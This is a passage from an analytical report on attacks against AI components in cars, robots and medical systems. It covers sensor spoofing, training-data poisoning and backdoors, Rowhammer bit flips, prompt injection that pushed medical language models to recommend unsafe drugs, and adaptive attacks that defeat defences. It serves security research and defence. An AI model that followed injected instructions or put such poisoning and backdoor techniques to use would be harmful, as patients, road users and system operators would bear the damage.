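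Real attackers may not need this mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of 4,600 inputs that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The analysts found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. However, fraudsters can fail often and keep trying, while someone who tampers with a road sign may attract attention.

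An attacker can also cause harm without making a model give a wrong answer. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker chooses inputs that make the model use more energy or take longer to respond. A driverless car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels another 7 metres if it detects a pedestrian half a second late.

### Sensors

An attacker can also feed false signals to a sensor. Lidar, for example, measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. A false pulse that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires looks like an object 30 metres away, because light travels the 60-metre round trip in that time. Similarly, a satellite positioning receiver that accepts counterfeit signals calculates a wrong position.

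*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots, drones and driverless cars, notes that false lidar signals can impair obstacle detection and false satellite signals can corrupt navigation. If nothing detects and contains the failure, it may cause a collision. The AI component may be interpreting its data correctly, so making it more accurate might not help. A second type of sensor helps if the attacker cannot deceive both, but *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) reports that earlier research has demonstrated attacks even on systems that combine several sensors.

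A false reading causes an accident only if it changes what the vehicle does. Choi and colleagues offer a way to calculate how an attacker with limited influence over single components could steer the whole system. They describe a car as a machine that moves between states such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating, parking and stopped. The attacker wants to bring it into one of these states, for instance to make it stop in fast traffic. In each state, the attacker has a probability α of forcing a chosen action. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The probability that the car takes the chosen action is therefore

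α + (1 − α) × p,

where p is the probability that it would have taken the action without an attack. If the attacker succeeds half the time and the car would have braked with a probability of 20 percent anyway, it brakes with a probability of 60 percent.

An attacker's best action in one state depends on what the attacker can do in later states. Suppose an attacker who wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane can make it start to park in 60 percent of attempts and decelerate in 30 percent. The attacker can then bring a parking car to a stop in 10 percent of attempts and a decelerating car in 50 percent. If we ignore what the car would do by itself, the route through parking succeeds in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 percent of cases and the route through decelerating in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent. Making the car decelerate is therefore the better first step, even though it fails more often than making the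 car park. A weakness in the software for decelerating can change the best attack on a car that is still keeping its lane, even if the lane-keeping software never uses the same data.

Changing a car's driving style can also make an attack harder without repairing the camera software. An attacker can stop a car that brakes for every possible hazard by making its camera software detect one small obstacle, but would have to simulate a blockage across several lanes to stop a car that prefers to drive around obstacles.

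Choi and colleagues present this as unfinished work and have not measured α for any real car. They also assume that an attack either produces the intended action or has no effect. A real attack could produce an action that neither the attacker nor the manufacturer expected, such as a swerve instead of a stop.

### Training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker puts false or altered examples into a model's training data. Some attacks reduce the model's overall accuracy, and developers can usually detect these because ordinary test scores fall. A targeted attack changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, so it has little effect on those scores.

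A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a wrong output whenever a certain trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels. The model learned to give the false label to any picture with the patch. Later experiments used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. Some attacks work without changing the labels, so a person who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

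Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs until somebody brings it to the road. Suppose an attacker has trained a detector to miss anybody who carries an umbrella with a particular pattern. If none of 100,000 test pictures contains that umbrella, the backdoor has no effect on the test score. A natural blind spot is easier to find, since a large enough random sample of road users will include some of the people the detector misses.

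Some industrial plants use machine learning to detect attacks on their control systems. Engineers often retrain these detectors on data from daily operation because normal readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining. The detector then learns to treat such signals as normal and raises no alarm during the real attack.

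According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning is difficult because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The documented cases they list are of services that kept learning from new data, such as spam filters. A plant's detector also keeps learning from new data if it is retrained regularly, but its sensor data are harder for outsiders to reach than a public email service.

Language models are more exposed because their developers collect text from all over the internet. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They poisoned some medical topics and kept others as controls. The medical centre NYU Langone reports that replacing as little as 0.001 percent of the training data with misinformation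 significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

A share of 0.001 percent is only one part in 100,000, but it can still be a lot of text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for training a very large model. In that case, 0.001 percent would be 110 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred books. An attacker could generate that much text with another language model but would still have to get it into the training set. Attacks on rare topics may need less text. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that depression, strokes and blood pressure appear often in The Pile but specific drugs appear rarely, so there are fewer correct statements about those drugs to outweigh false ones. The experiment measured the risk in what the models wrote and did not involve patients, who would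 be injured only if they or their doctors acted on a dangerous answer.

### Stored parameters

A trained model is a long list of numbers in a computer's memory, and changing a single one can be enough to disable it. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated this in *GPUHammer* on the Nvidia A6000, a graphics processor for workstations and cloud servers, using an effect called Rowhammer. The processor's memory stores bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program rapidly accesses one row thousands of times, cells in nearby rows can lose charge, flipping their bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This lets an attacker change data without permission to write to it. On the A6000, a flip required at least 12,300 accesses within the 22 milliseconds before the chip refreshed its charges. The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested.

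The researchers assumed that the attacker can run programs on the same processor as the victim, as can happen when cloud customers take turns on it, and that the memory's error correction is off, which is the default on such systems. They attacked five image recognition models that stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. They used four of the eight vulnerable bits and made 50 attempts with each bit on each model. For each attempt, they moved the model in memory so that a different weight landed on the vulnerable bit.

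With two of the bits, the worst of 50 attempts reduced average accuracy from 71 percent to about 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. With the other two, the worst attempt reduced it by only 0.02 percentage points. Eight attempts with one of the damaging bits were enough to reduce the models' accuracy by more than 99 percent.

As with accidental hardware faults, the effect depends on which bit flips. The damaging flips changed the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1, which multiplies a 16-bit number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. In the linear model above, a pixel with a value of 0.5 would then add about 328 to the score, compared with the 11.8 the attacker could add by slightly changing every pixel. The harmless flips affected less significant bits and changed a weight by about 6 percent at most.

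Lin and colleagues could not do the same to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight bits was in the critical position. They also found no flips on two other Nvidia processors, the RTX 3080 and the A100. Error correction can stop the attack on the A6000, but it slows machine learning programs by 3 to 10 percent.

Many models in small devices store their weights as short whole numbers, a technique called quantization, so a flipped bit cannot multiply a weight by 65,536. According to *DeepHammer* (2020), an attacker has to flip several precisely chosen bits in such a model, and flipping additional bits reduces the damage. Random hardware faults are therefore unlikely to have the same effect, and a model that tolerates random flips may still be vulnerable to a deliberately chosen set.

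The assumptions of *GPUHammer* fit shared servers, such as those a hospital might rent to analyse scans, better than they fit the computer in a car. To attack a car this way, someone would first need to get a program onto its computer, and with that much access they may have easier ways to cause a crash. A radiologist would soon notice the collapse in accuracy, because the scan software would be producing nonsense, but a car might have only a few seconds to react.

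### Instructions to language-based controllers

Some robots and medical assistants use a language model to decide what to do. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for a command. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with a decades-old flaw in database software, which executed commands that attackers typed into ordinary text fields.

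Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the command. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the command in something the model will read, such as a web page or a patient's file, and the user may be the victim. Agents are especially exposed because they feed the results of one step into the next, so a single hidden sentence can influence a series of actions.

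In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such attacks could make commercial language models recommend unsafe treatments. They simulated 216 dialogues between patients and models and inserted malicious text through a simulated webhook, a way for one web service to send data to another. The attacks succeeded in 94.4 percent of all trials and in 91.7 percent of trials with the most dangerous scenarios. These scenarios included drugs that must not be taken in pregnancy, such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

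In the experiment, the models rarely resisted the malicious text once it reached them, but the experiment did not measure how often an attacker could get text into a real patient's conversation, or how often a pharmacist would refuse to supply the drug. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* supports the finding with different tasks. It used real patient data and found both open and proprietary models vulnerable to malicious instructions in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

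Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction without any harmful language can make a robot move dangerously, so an attacker may not need a suspicious command. For example, carrying out "Put the pan on the shelf" could scald someone if the pan is full of hot oil. A filter that looks for harmful words would let this instruction through because it does not check where the arm will move or who is nearby.

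Robots differ in how much they depend on language, so the medical results do not transfer directly to them. The robots that Fei and colleagues tested, for example, depended little on the wording of their instructions. A malicious sentence might have little effect on such a robot, while a shifted camera could make it fail. Prompt injection is probably more dangerous for a robot in which a language model writes the plan and separate software carries it out, because every later movement depends on the written plan.

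### The supply chain

Few manufacturers build an AI component alone. They may start with another company's trained model, adapt it with their own data, and use free software written by strangers. An attacker can tamper with any of these before the manufacturer receives them.

A tampered model can contain a backdoor from the start. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that survive fine-tuning, the additional training a buyer uses to adapt a model to a new task. Some also survive safety training. This is plausible because the buyer's data are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the new training doesn't correct the model's response to it.

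Attackers can also change the training software without touching the data or the finished model. Training normally involves random choices, such as which parts of a network to switch off temporarily in each round. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulated these choices to make a model less accurate on selected categories. A manufacturer who examined the training pictures would find nothing wrong. In a pedestrian detector, the selected category could be children or wheelchair users, and the lower accuracy might look like an ordinary weakness caused by too few examples.

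Alber and colleagues' experiment also shows how a shared dataset can spread an attack. Anyone who trains a medical model on a poisoned copy of The Pile receives the same misinformation, even if their own software is secure. Dataset publishers can provide checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed since publication, but these do not reveal misinformation that was already in the original. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage their outputs can cause.

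### What an attacker adds to a flaw

The same flaw can lead to an accident or an attack. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure. The two cases differ in how often the failure coincides with danger.

An attacker can choose when a failure happens. Suppose stray reflections blind a car's lidar for one second in every 1,000 hours of driving. If the reflections are unrelated to pedestrians, the probability that the lidar is blind when someone steps onto the road is one in 3.6 million. An attacker with a laser can wait until someone steps onto the road and then blind the lidar.

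An attacker can also try many times and reuse whatever works. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Once a sticker on a road sign works, the attacker can leave it there for every passing car that runs the same software.

The number of vehicles or patients at risk depends on the type of attack. A laser has to be aimed at a particular car, and a sticker affects only one place. Rowhammer is hard to use on a large scale because some chips are more vulnerable than others. But a tampered model can reach a whole fleet through a routine software update. If the trigger is a date or a radio message, thousands of cars could fail in the same minute, and any backup computer running the same model would fail too.

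## Do laboratory attacks work against real products?

Researchers have demonstrated most of these attacks on a single model in a laboratory. A product is harder to fool because it may combine several sensors and smooth their readings over time, and because its view of the target keeps changing. An attack that fools one model may therefore not change what a car does.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and found that few researchers had checked whether their attacks work against real products. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. A newer paper, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reports that a camouflage pattern for cars misled detectors in 66 to 73 percent of physical tests, but the target was a 1:18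 scale model car and the detectors were not controlling a vehicle.

### Traffic signs

In a 2018 experiment, Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to make a road sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The classifier only identified signs and did not control a vehicle. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recognition system. The researchers had no access to the car's software, but their altered speed limit signs consistently fooled the system in real driving conditions.

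An attack that works against one car may not work against others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes a broader test of published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked very reliably against certain functions but did not generalise to others, so the overall success rate was much lower than expected.

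One likely reason is a design called spatial memorisation, which is common in today's commercial systems. Once a car with this design has recognised a sign, it keeps the result even if the camera no longer detects the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore prevent the car from recognising it at any point during the approach. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 95 percent of frames, the car sees the sign in 40 frames, and one detection is enough for the car to remember it. If the frames are independent, the attack succeeds with a probability of

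0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13.

Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a fake sign. A fake sign that fools the car in 5 percent of frames would enter its memory within 40 frames with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. Real frames are not independent, and a manufacturer can require several detections before the car accepts a sign, so these figures only illustrate the asymmetry. An attacker's failure to hide a sign from a car is therefore little evidence that the car resists fake ones.

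The test covered only published attacks. Someone who bought one of these cars and refined a pattern by testing it on the car might have more success. On the other hand, if a car only shows the speed limit on the dashboard, the driver can still see a sign that the car misses.

### From a wrong detection to a collision

Researchers have to measure what the vehicle does to find out whether an attack is dangerous. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tests three earlier attacks that hide objects from four popular detectors. It includes the tracking, planning and control software in the tests, and identifies limitations that keep the attacks from strongly affecting the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which even attacks that caused over 70 percent misdetection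 could fail to affect a complete driving system.

Zhang and colleagues explain where attacks fail. An attack has to last long enough to get past the tracker and may also have to cause errors in the software that predicts other road users' movements. In one study of attacks on such prediction software, sustaining the error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one. A false obstacle far ahead does not make a car brake hard, while a nearby one is difficult to fake because a real object at that distance would return a dense cloud of lidar points.

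Details of a product's software can also block an attack that works on a simpler research system. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a neural network to predict an object's movement only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It makes no prediction for slow or stationary objects. Another group had placed objects around a parked car to make driving software predict that the car would move, which caused unnecessary hard braking. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not make a prediction for a parked car.

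The extra software can also help the attacker. A tracker may turn intermittent false detections into a steady false track. If an attacker uses a laser to create a moving ghost car at medium range, the prediction software may calculate that it will cross the victim's path, and the planner may brake hard. The attacker then does not have to fake an object at close range. Combining sensors does not always prevent attacks either, since researchers have built objects that both camera and lidar fail to detect.

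Some functions also have fewer steps at which an error can be filtered out before it affects the car. Lane keeping depends directly on where the software detects the lane. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites an experiment in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time. A low success rate for attacks on sign recognition is therefore little evidence of how well attacks on lane keeping would work.

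### Lidar attacks on moving vehicles

Early lidar attacks were also less effective against complete perception software. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying known laser attacks against Apollo created no false obstacles. A real car seven metres away produced a much wider pattern with many more points than the attack. Zhang and colleagues report that attacks designed around the weaknesses of a particular detector need only a few false points.

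The most realistic test so far is by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had worked only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 15 metres. Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that uses an infrared camera to find a lidar and a motor to follow it, and fires laser pulses at it from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, they drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane.

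At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. A car that first detected a person in its lane at that distance and took another half second to respond would travel 8.3 metres before braking and hit the person at about 39 km/h.

The result is weaker for lidars with pulse fingerprinting. These devices check whether a returning pulse is their own, so Sato and colleagues developed a different attack for them. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian 100 percent of the time at distances over 40 metres but only 50 percent between 20 and 30 metres. Without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian only 49 percent of the time at that range, so the attack had no measurable effect there. A better detector might have seen the pedestrian in time to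 brake.

No self-driving software controlled the car in these tests. In a separate experiment, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it, at a speed limited to 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that existed only in the false lidar data and stayed there while the attack lasted.

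This crash shows that a false sensor signal can get through a complete driving system and cause a collision. Autoware.ai found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, which requires no trained model, so the crash is not evidence of a machine learning failure. The experiment did not involve a commercial robotaxi, and Sato and colleagues expect that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. They informed several manufacturers before publishing. They acknowledge that their device is expensive, but see no major technical obstacle to using it on public roads.

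### Collisions in simulation

A test is closed-loop if the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next. Crashing real cars at speed is dangerous and expensive, so researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulators or with small model cars. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), which is about luring a car to a place the attacker chooses, the physical target was a small model car that drove indoors behind another model car with a phone screen on its back.

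*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes an attack that uses mirrors instead of a laser. The mirrors reflect the lidar's own pulses so that the car detects an obstacle that isn't there, and six mirrors can produce one about the size of a vehicle. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attacked car braked and the car behind crashed into it at high speed. The collision also depended on how the researchers had programmed the following car, which reacted late.

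Newer driving systems may use a single neural network to turn camera pictures into a planned path. Zhang and colleagues exclude these systems from their review, so its findings about trackers and separate prediction software may not apply to them. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patch attacks on planners of this type. On one recorded drive, the collision rate of two planners doubled from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. Those figures would fit one and two collisions in six scenes, so the sample may be very small. The share of cases in which one planner came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent, which is more informative because the rate was low without the attack. On the single drive, the patches never made a car leave the road or enter the wrong lane. The benchmark scores planned paths against recorded drives, so it cannot show whether a car would correct its mistake a moment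 later.

### Recorded interference with systems in use

Attackers have repeatedly interfered with safety-critical systems outside the laboratory, but the best-known cases did not depend on fooling a trained model. Two of them, Stuxnet and Triton, targeted controllers that follow written programs. The Stuxnet worm, which analysts discovered in 2010, reprogrammed industrial controllers and damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. In 2017, the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which are supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency.

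Aircraft crews flying near conflict zones have often reported false satellite positions since 2023. The false signals affect the satellite receiver, which calculates its position with fixed equations rather than AI, but they would also affect an AI system that used that position. In a car or drone that also has other sensors, the false signal would have to outweigh those sensors' readings. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that waits for moments when it does.

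In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped as they would for many real obstacles, and the protesters needed no laser or knowledge of the software. A stopped car can be a hazard on a fast road or in front of an ambulance, but stopping a car is far less serious than making it run someone over.

These records differ in quality. Analysts could examine the code of Stuxnet and Triton, so there is little doubt that somebody wrote them to interfere with the controllers. Pilots can often recognise a false position because it conflicts with their other instruments, but their reports rarely establish who sent the signal or whether the sender was targeting airliners. Some recorded attacks may never have happened. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to poison the town's drinking water by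 changing a setting at the treatment plant. The FBI later said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion.

### Why are there so few known attacks on AI components?

There is no well-established case on record of an attacker injuring someone by feeding adversarial inputs to a driverless car or an industrial robot. This may mean that such attacks are a minor safety risk so far. The sign recognition tests support this interpretation, because published attacks were much less successful against commercial systems than expected. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier options, such as throwing rocks.

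The absence of known cases may instead reflect weak detection or weak motive. If the attacker's laser is gone when investigators arrive and the car has not stored its raw sensor data, they may blame the crash on a stray reflection. Motives can also change. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might attack a lidar to damage the reputation of driverless cars, which a rock would do less effectively.

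Published attacks on sign recognition can work reliably against a particular commercial function, but they do not generalise to others. Lidar experiments show that an attacker with good equipment could blind the sensor of a fast-moving car. No public test has shown that a commercial robotaxi would respond safely, so the lack of recorded attacks on lidar cannot be attributed to strong protection.

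To distinguish the explanations, independent testers could attack current products and researchers could search stored sensor data. If protection is strong, the testers should usually fail, and data from public roads may contain failed attempts by real attackers. If attackers have little motive, the testers should often succeed, but the data should contain hardly any real attempts. If detection is weak, a new search of old data should find attacks that investigators had recorded as ordinary faults.

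Such a search would have to cover a lot of driving. If attacks occurred at random and a search that catches every attack found none in 100 million kilometres, the true rate would be below about 3 per 100 million kilometres with 95 percent confidence. If the search caught only half of the attacks that testers had planted, the limit would double to 6. These limits would apply only to the period of the search, because one widely reported success could prompt others to copy the attack.

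## Can better training remove the weaknesses?

A car that remembers road signs or compares several sensors can often tolerate a flawed model, but the flaw remains. Developers would need fewer such protections if they could remove it through training. A flaw that training cannot remove is inherent in the model.

### More and better data

A learning curve plots a model's accuracy against the amount of training data. According to the National Academies committee, these curves often follow regular scaling laws, so developers can extrapolate from exploratory training runs to estimate how much data they need.

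Suppose a model trained on a million pictures has an error rate of 1 percent, and the rate halves whenever the dataset grows tenfold. An error rate of 0.1 percent would then require about 2 billion pictures. An error rate of one in a billion would require about 2 × 10²⁹ pictures, which nobody could collect. This rate of improvement is hypothetical, but on any curve of this type, each further reduction requires more data than the last.

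Some errors remain however much data developers collect. The committee separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy measurements, wrong labels and things the sensors cannot observe. Better sensors and more careful labelling remove only part of the aleatoric uncertainty, since a camera still cannot see around a corner, for example. In finding 3-1, the committee attributes the significant error rates of machine learning components to both incomplete sensing and their statistical nature. It therefore concludes that the system has to hedge against uncertainty, for instance by slowing down, and that the component has to supply calibrated estimates of its uncertainty (findings 3-2 and 3-5).

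For rare cases, what the training data contains matters more than how much there is. If wheelchair users appear in one in 100,000 street pictures, a million random pictures will include about ten that show them. In scenario-based development, engineers divide the operational domain into situations, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain. They set an accuracy target for each situation, collect enough data to reach it, and give more weight in training to errors that would cause more severe harm. Under finding 3-4, developers should therefore specify how much training data a component needs and how it must vary. Developers can also break spurious correlations by changing the backgrounds of training pictures, and under finding 3-6, components should be tested for any such correlations they have learned.

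The committee calls this approach promising but gives no measurements of how much it reduces errors. It also works only for situations that somebody thought of. Collecting novel examples is paradoxical because developers usually train on the examples they collect, which are then no longer novel. Engineers can hold back some known objects and check whether a novelty detector flags them, but this test is informative only if future novelties resemble those objects, which nobody can check before deployment, according to finding 3-7. In finding 3-3, the committee calls for a permanent cycle of detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining, which removes blind spots only after the system has encountered them.

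Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, approximates the probability that the next case will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of cases recorded. If a fleet has recorded a million driving situations and 200 of them were the only one of their kind, about one in 5,000 future situations will be of a new kind, assuming the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions.

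According to Finding 3-8, current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. The committee wants developers to redesign the components to maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operational domain. It treats the shortfall as a serious engineering problem, but not an impossible one.

### Adversarial training

Random pictures rarely contain the changes an attacker would make, so developers have to produce such changes themselves. In adversarial training, they look for the parameters θ that minimise

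average over all pictures of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the picture, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output f_θ gets worse. The maximum covers all changes within a fixed limit. On a common benchmark, no pixel value may change by more than 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this procedure:

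1. Add a small random change to the picture.
2. Calculate the gradient and move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any value that has moved by more than 8/255 to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture, while also counting the loss on the original.

They repeat this throughout training, because a change that fooled the old parameters may not be the worst one for the new parameters.

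RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with an automated set of four attacks. It ranks them by their accuracy under these attacks, or by a lower figure if another attack is known to have done more damage. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cars, birds and ships. An ordinary model on the list gets 94.78 percent of the unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones. An adversarially trained model from 2018 reached 44.04 percent under attack. In April 2026, the best score was 73.71 percent, from a model that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. The National Academies committee had reported that researchers could not get much above 70 percent, so the best score has hardly improved since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists the same model first.

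So the best model misclassifies about one in four attacked pictures, although CIFAR-10 is far simpler than a street scene. With 100 categories instead of ten, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66 percent. Both scores are upper limits, because a stronger attack could only lower them.

Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation and data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step takes nine times the usual computation, and their best model needed over 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic images.

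Training models to resist attacks also makes them less accurate when nobody is attacking. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where there was a figure for an ordinary model with exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points less on CIFAR-100, the version with 100 categories, and 8.5 points less on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models.

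The linear model that illustrated evasion attacks also shows one reason for the loss. Suppose a pixel is on average 4/255 brighter in pictures with a pedestrian than in pictures without one, which makes it a faint but useful clue. An attacker allowed to change the pixel by 8/255 can reverse this clue, so adversarial training gives the pixel little weight. Without that training, the model might have combined thousands of such clues to identify a pedestrian in fog.

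Whether robustness is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how common attacks are. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the most robust model misclassifies 6.3 percent without an attack and 26.3 percent under attack. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model makes fewer errors only when attackers alter more than about 7 percent of all pictures. The threshold falls to about 1.5 percent if the robust model is instead compared with the weaker ordinary model on RobustBench. On real roads, the share of altered pictures is probably far below either figure. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and an attacker would choose the most dangerous moment.

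### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Unlike a high score under known attacks, it rules out a better attack within that limit.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed into a widely used form in 2019, turns an ordinary classifier into one with such a proof. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, classifies all the copies, and gives the most frequent answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the noisy copies of the changed picture look much like those of the original, so the shares of the votes can shift only a little. The answer is certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

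R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most frequent answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the quantiles are 2.326 and −2.326. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is

0.125 × 4.652 ≈ 0.58.

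R limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 0.58 spread evenly changes each value by less than half a brightness step. Changing every value by two steps, as in the attack on the linear model described earlier, has a length of about 3.0, far above the certificate's limit. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a length of 1.7, so the certificate does not cover that change or the larger change made by a sticker.

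More noise does not always enlarge the radius, because it also hides the object. If σ rises to 1 and the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.52. The software also has to estimate the probabilities from samples, which can take thousands of runs per picture. Because these are estimates, the proof holds only at the confidence level the developers chose.

Fog, a turned camera and an unfamiliar vehicle all change a picture by far more than any practical certified radius. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the model labels a pedestrian as a statue in 99 percent of the noisy copies, the formula certifies that wrong label.

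The National Academies committee concludes that certification covers only highly restricted types of attack and does not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Randomised smoothing scales better because it only needs the model's outputs, but it has to run the model many times for each input, which is a problem for a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

Other certificates cover patches such as stickers. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) notes that these certificates require assumptions about the size and number of patches. The paper compares two certified defences with nine that offer no proof. With one patch in the scene and a common detector, the certified defences detected people with an average precision of about 69 percent, while the best of the others achieved 87 percent. An engineer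 may therefore have to choose between a proof for a narrow case and better results in tests.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

Developers can add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, rather than make the model itself robust. These detectors often work well until an attacker takes them into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the threat model.

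An attacker can usually account for the detector by looking for a change that lowers both the pedestrian's score and the detector's alarm signal, rather than the change that lowers the score most. In the earlier linear example, the attacker could lower the pedestrian's score of 5 by 11.8, and so could give up more than half of that reduction to avoid the alarm and still hide the pedestrian.

Some defences only make the gradient hard to calculate. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's score from 73.71 to 75.28 percent under RobustBench's four automated attacks. An adapted attack, which used a smooth approximation of the add-on to calculate gradients, reduced the score to 73.10 percent, slightly below that of the model without the add-on. With 100 categories, the score fell from 44.78 to 42.25 percent,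 also below the original model's 42.66 percent. Bunzel still gives the uncorrected 75.28 percent as the best result.

Developers often test their own defences too weakly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on 13 published defences. For one of these defences, the developers' supposedly adaptive attack had worked hardly better than an attack that ignored the defence. The paper treats this as a warning sign that the adaptive attack was poorly designed.

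The strongest recent evidence concerns language models, which matters for medical assistants and for robots that take written instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. It adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. Most of the defences failed in over 90 percent of attacks, although the original tests of most of them had found attack success rates near zero.

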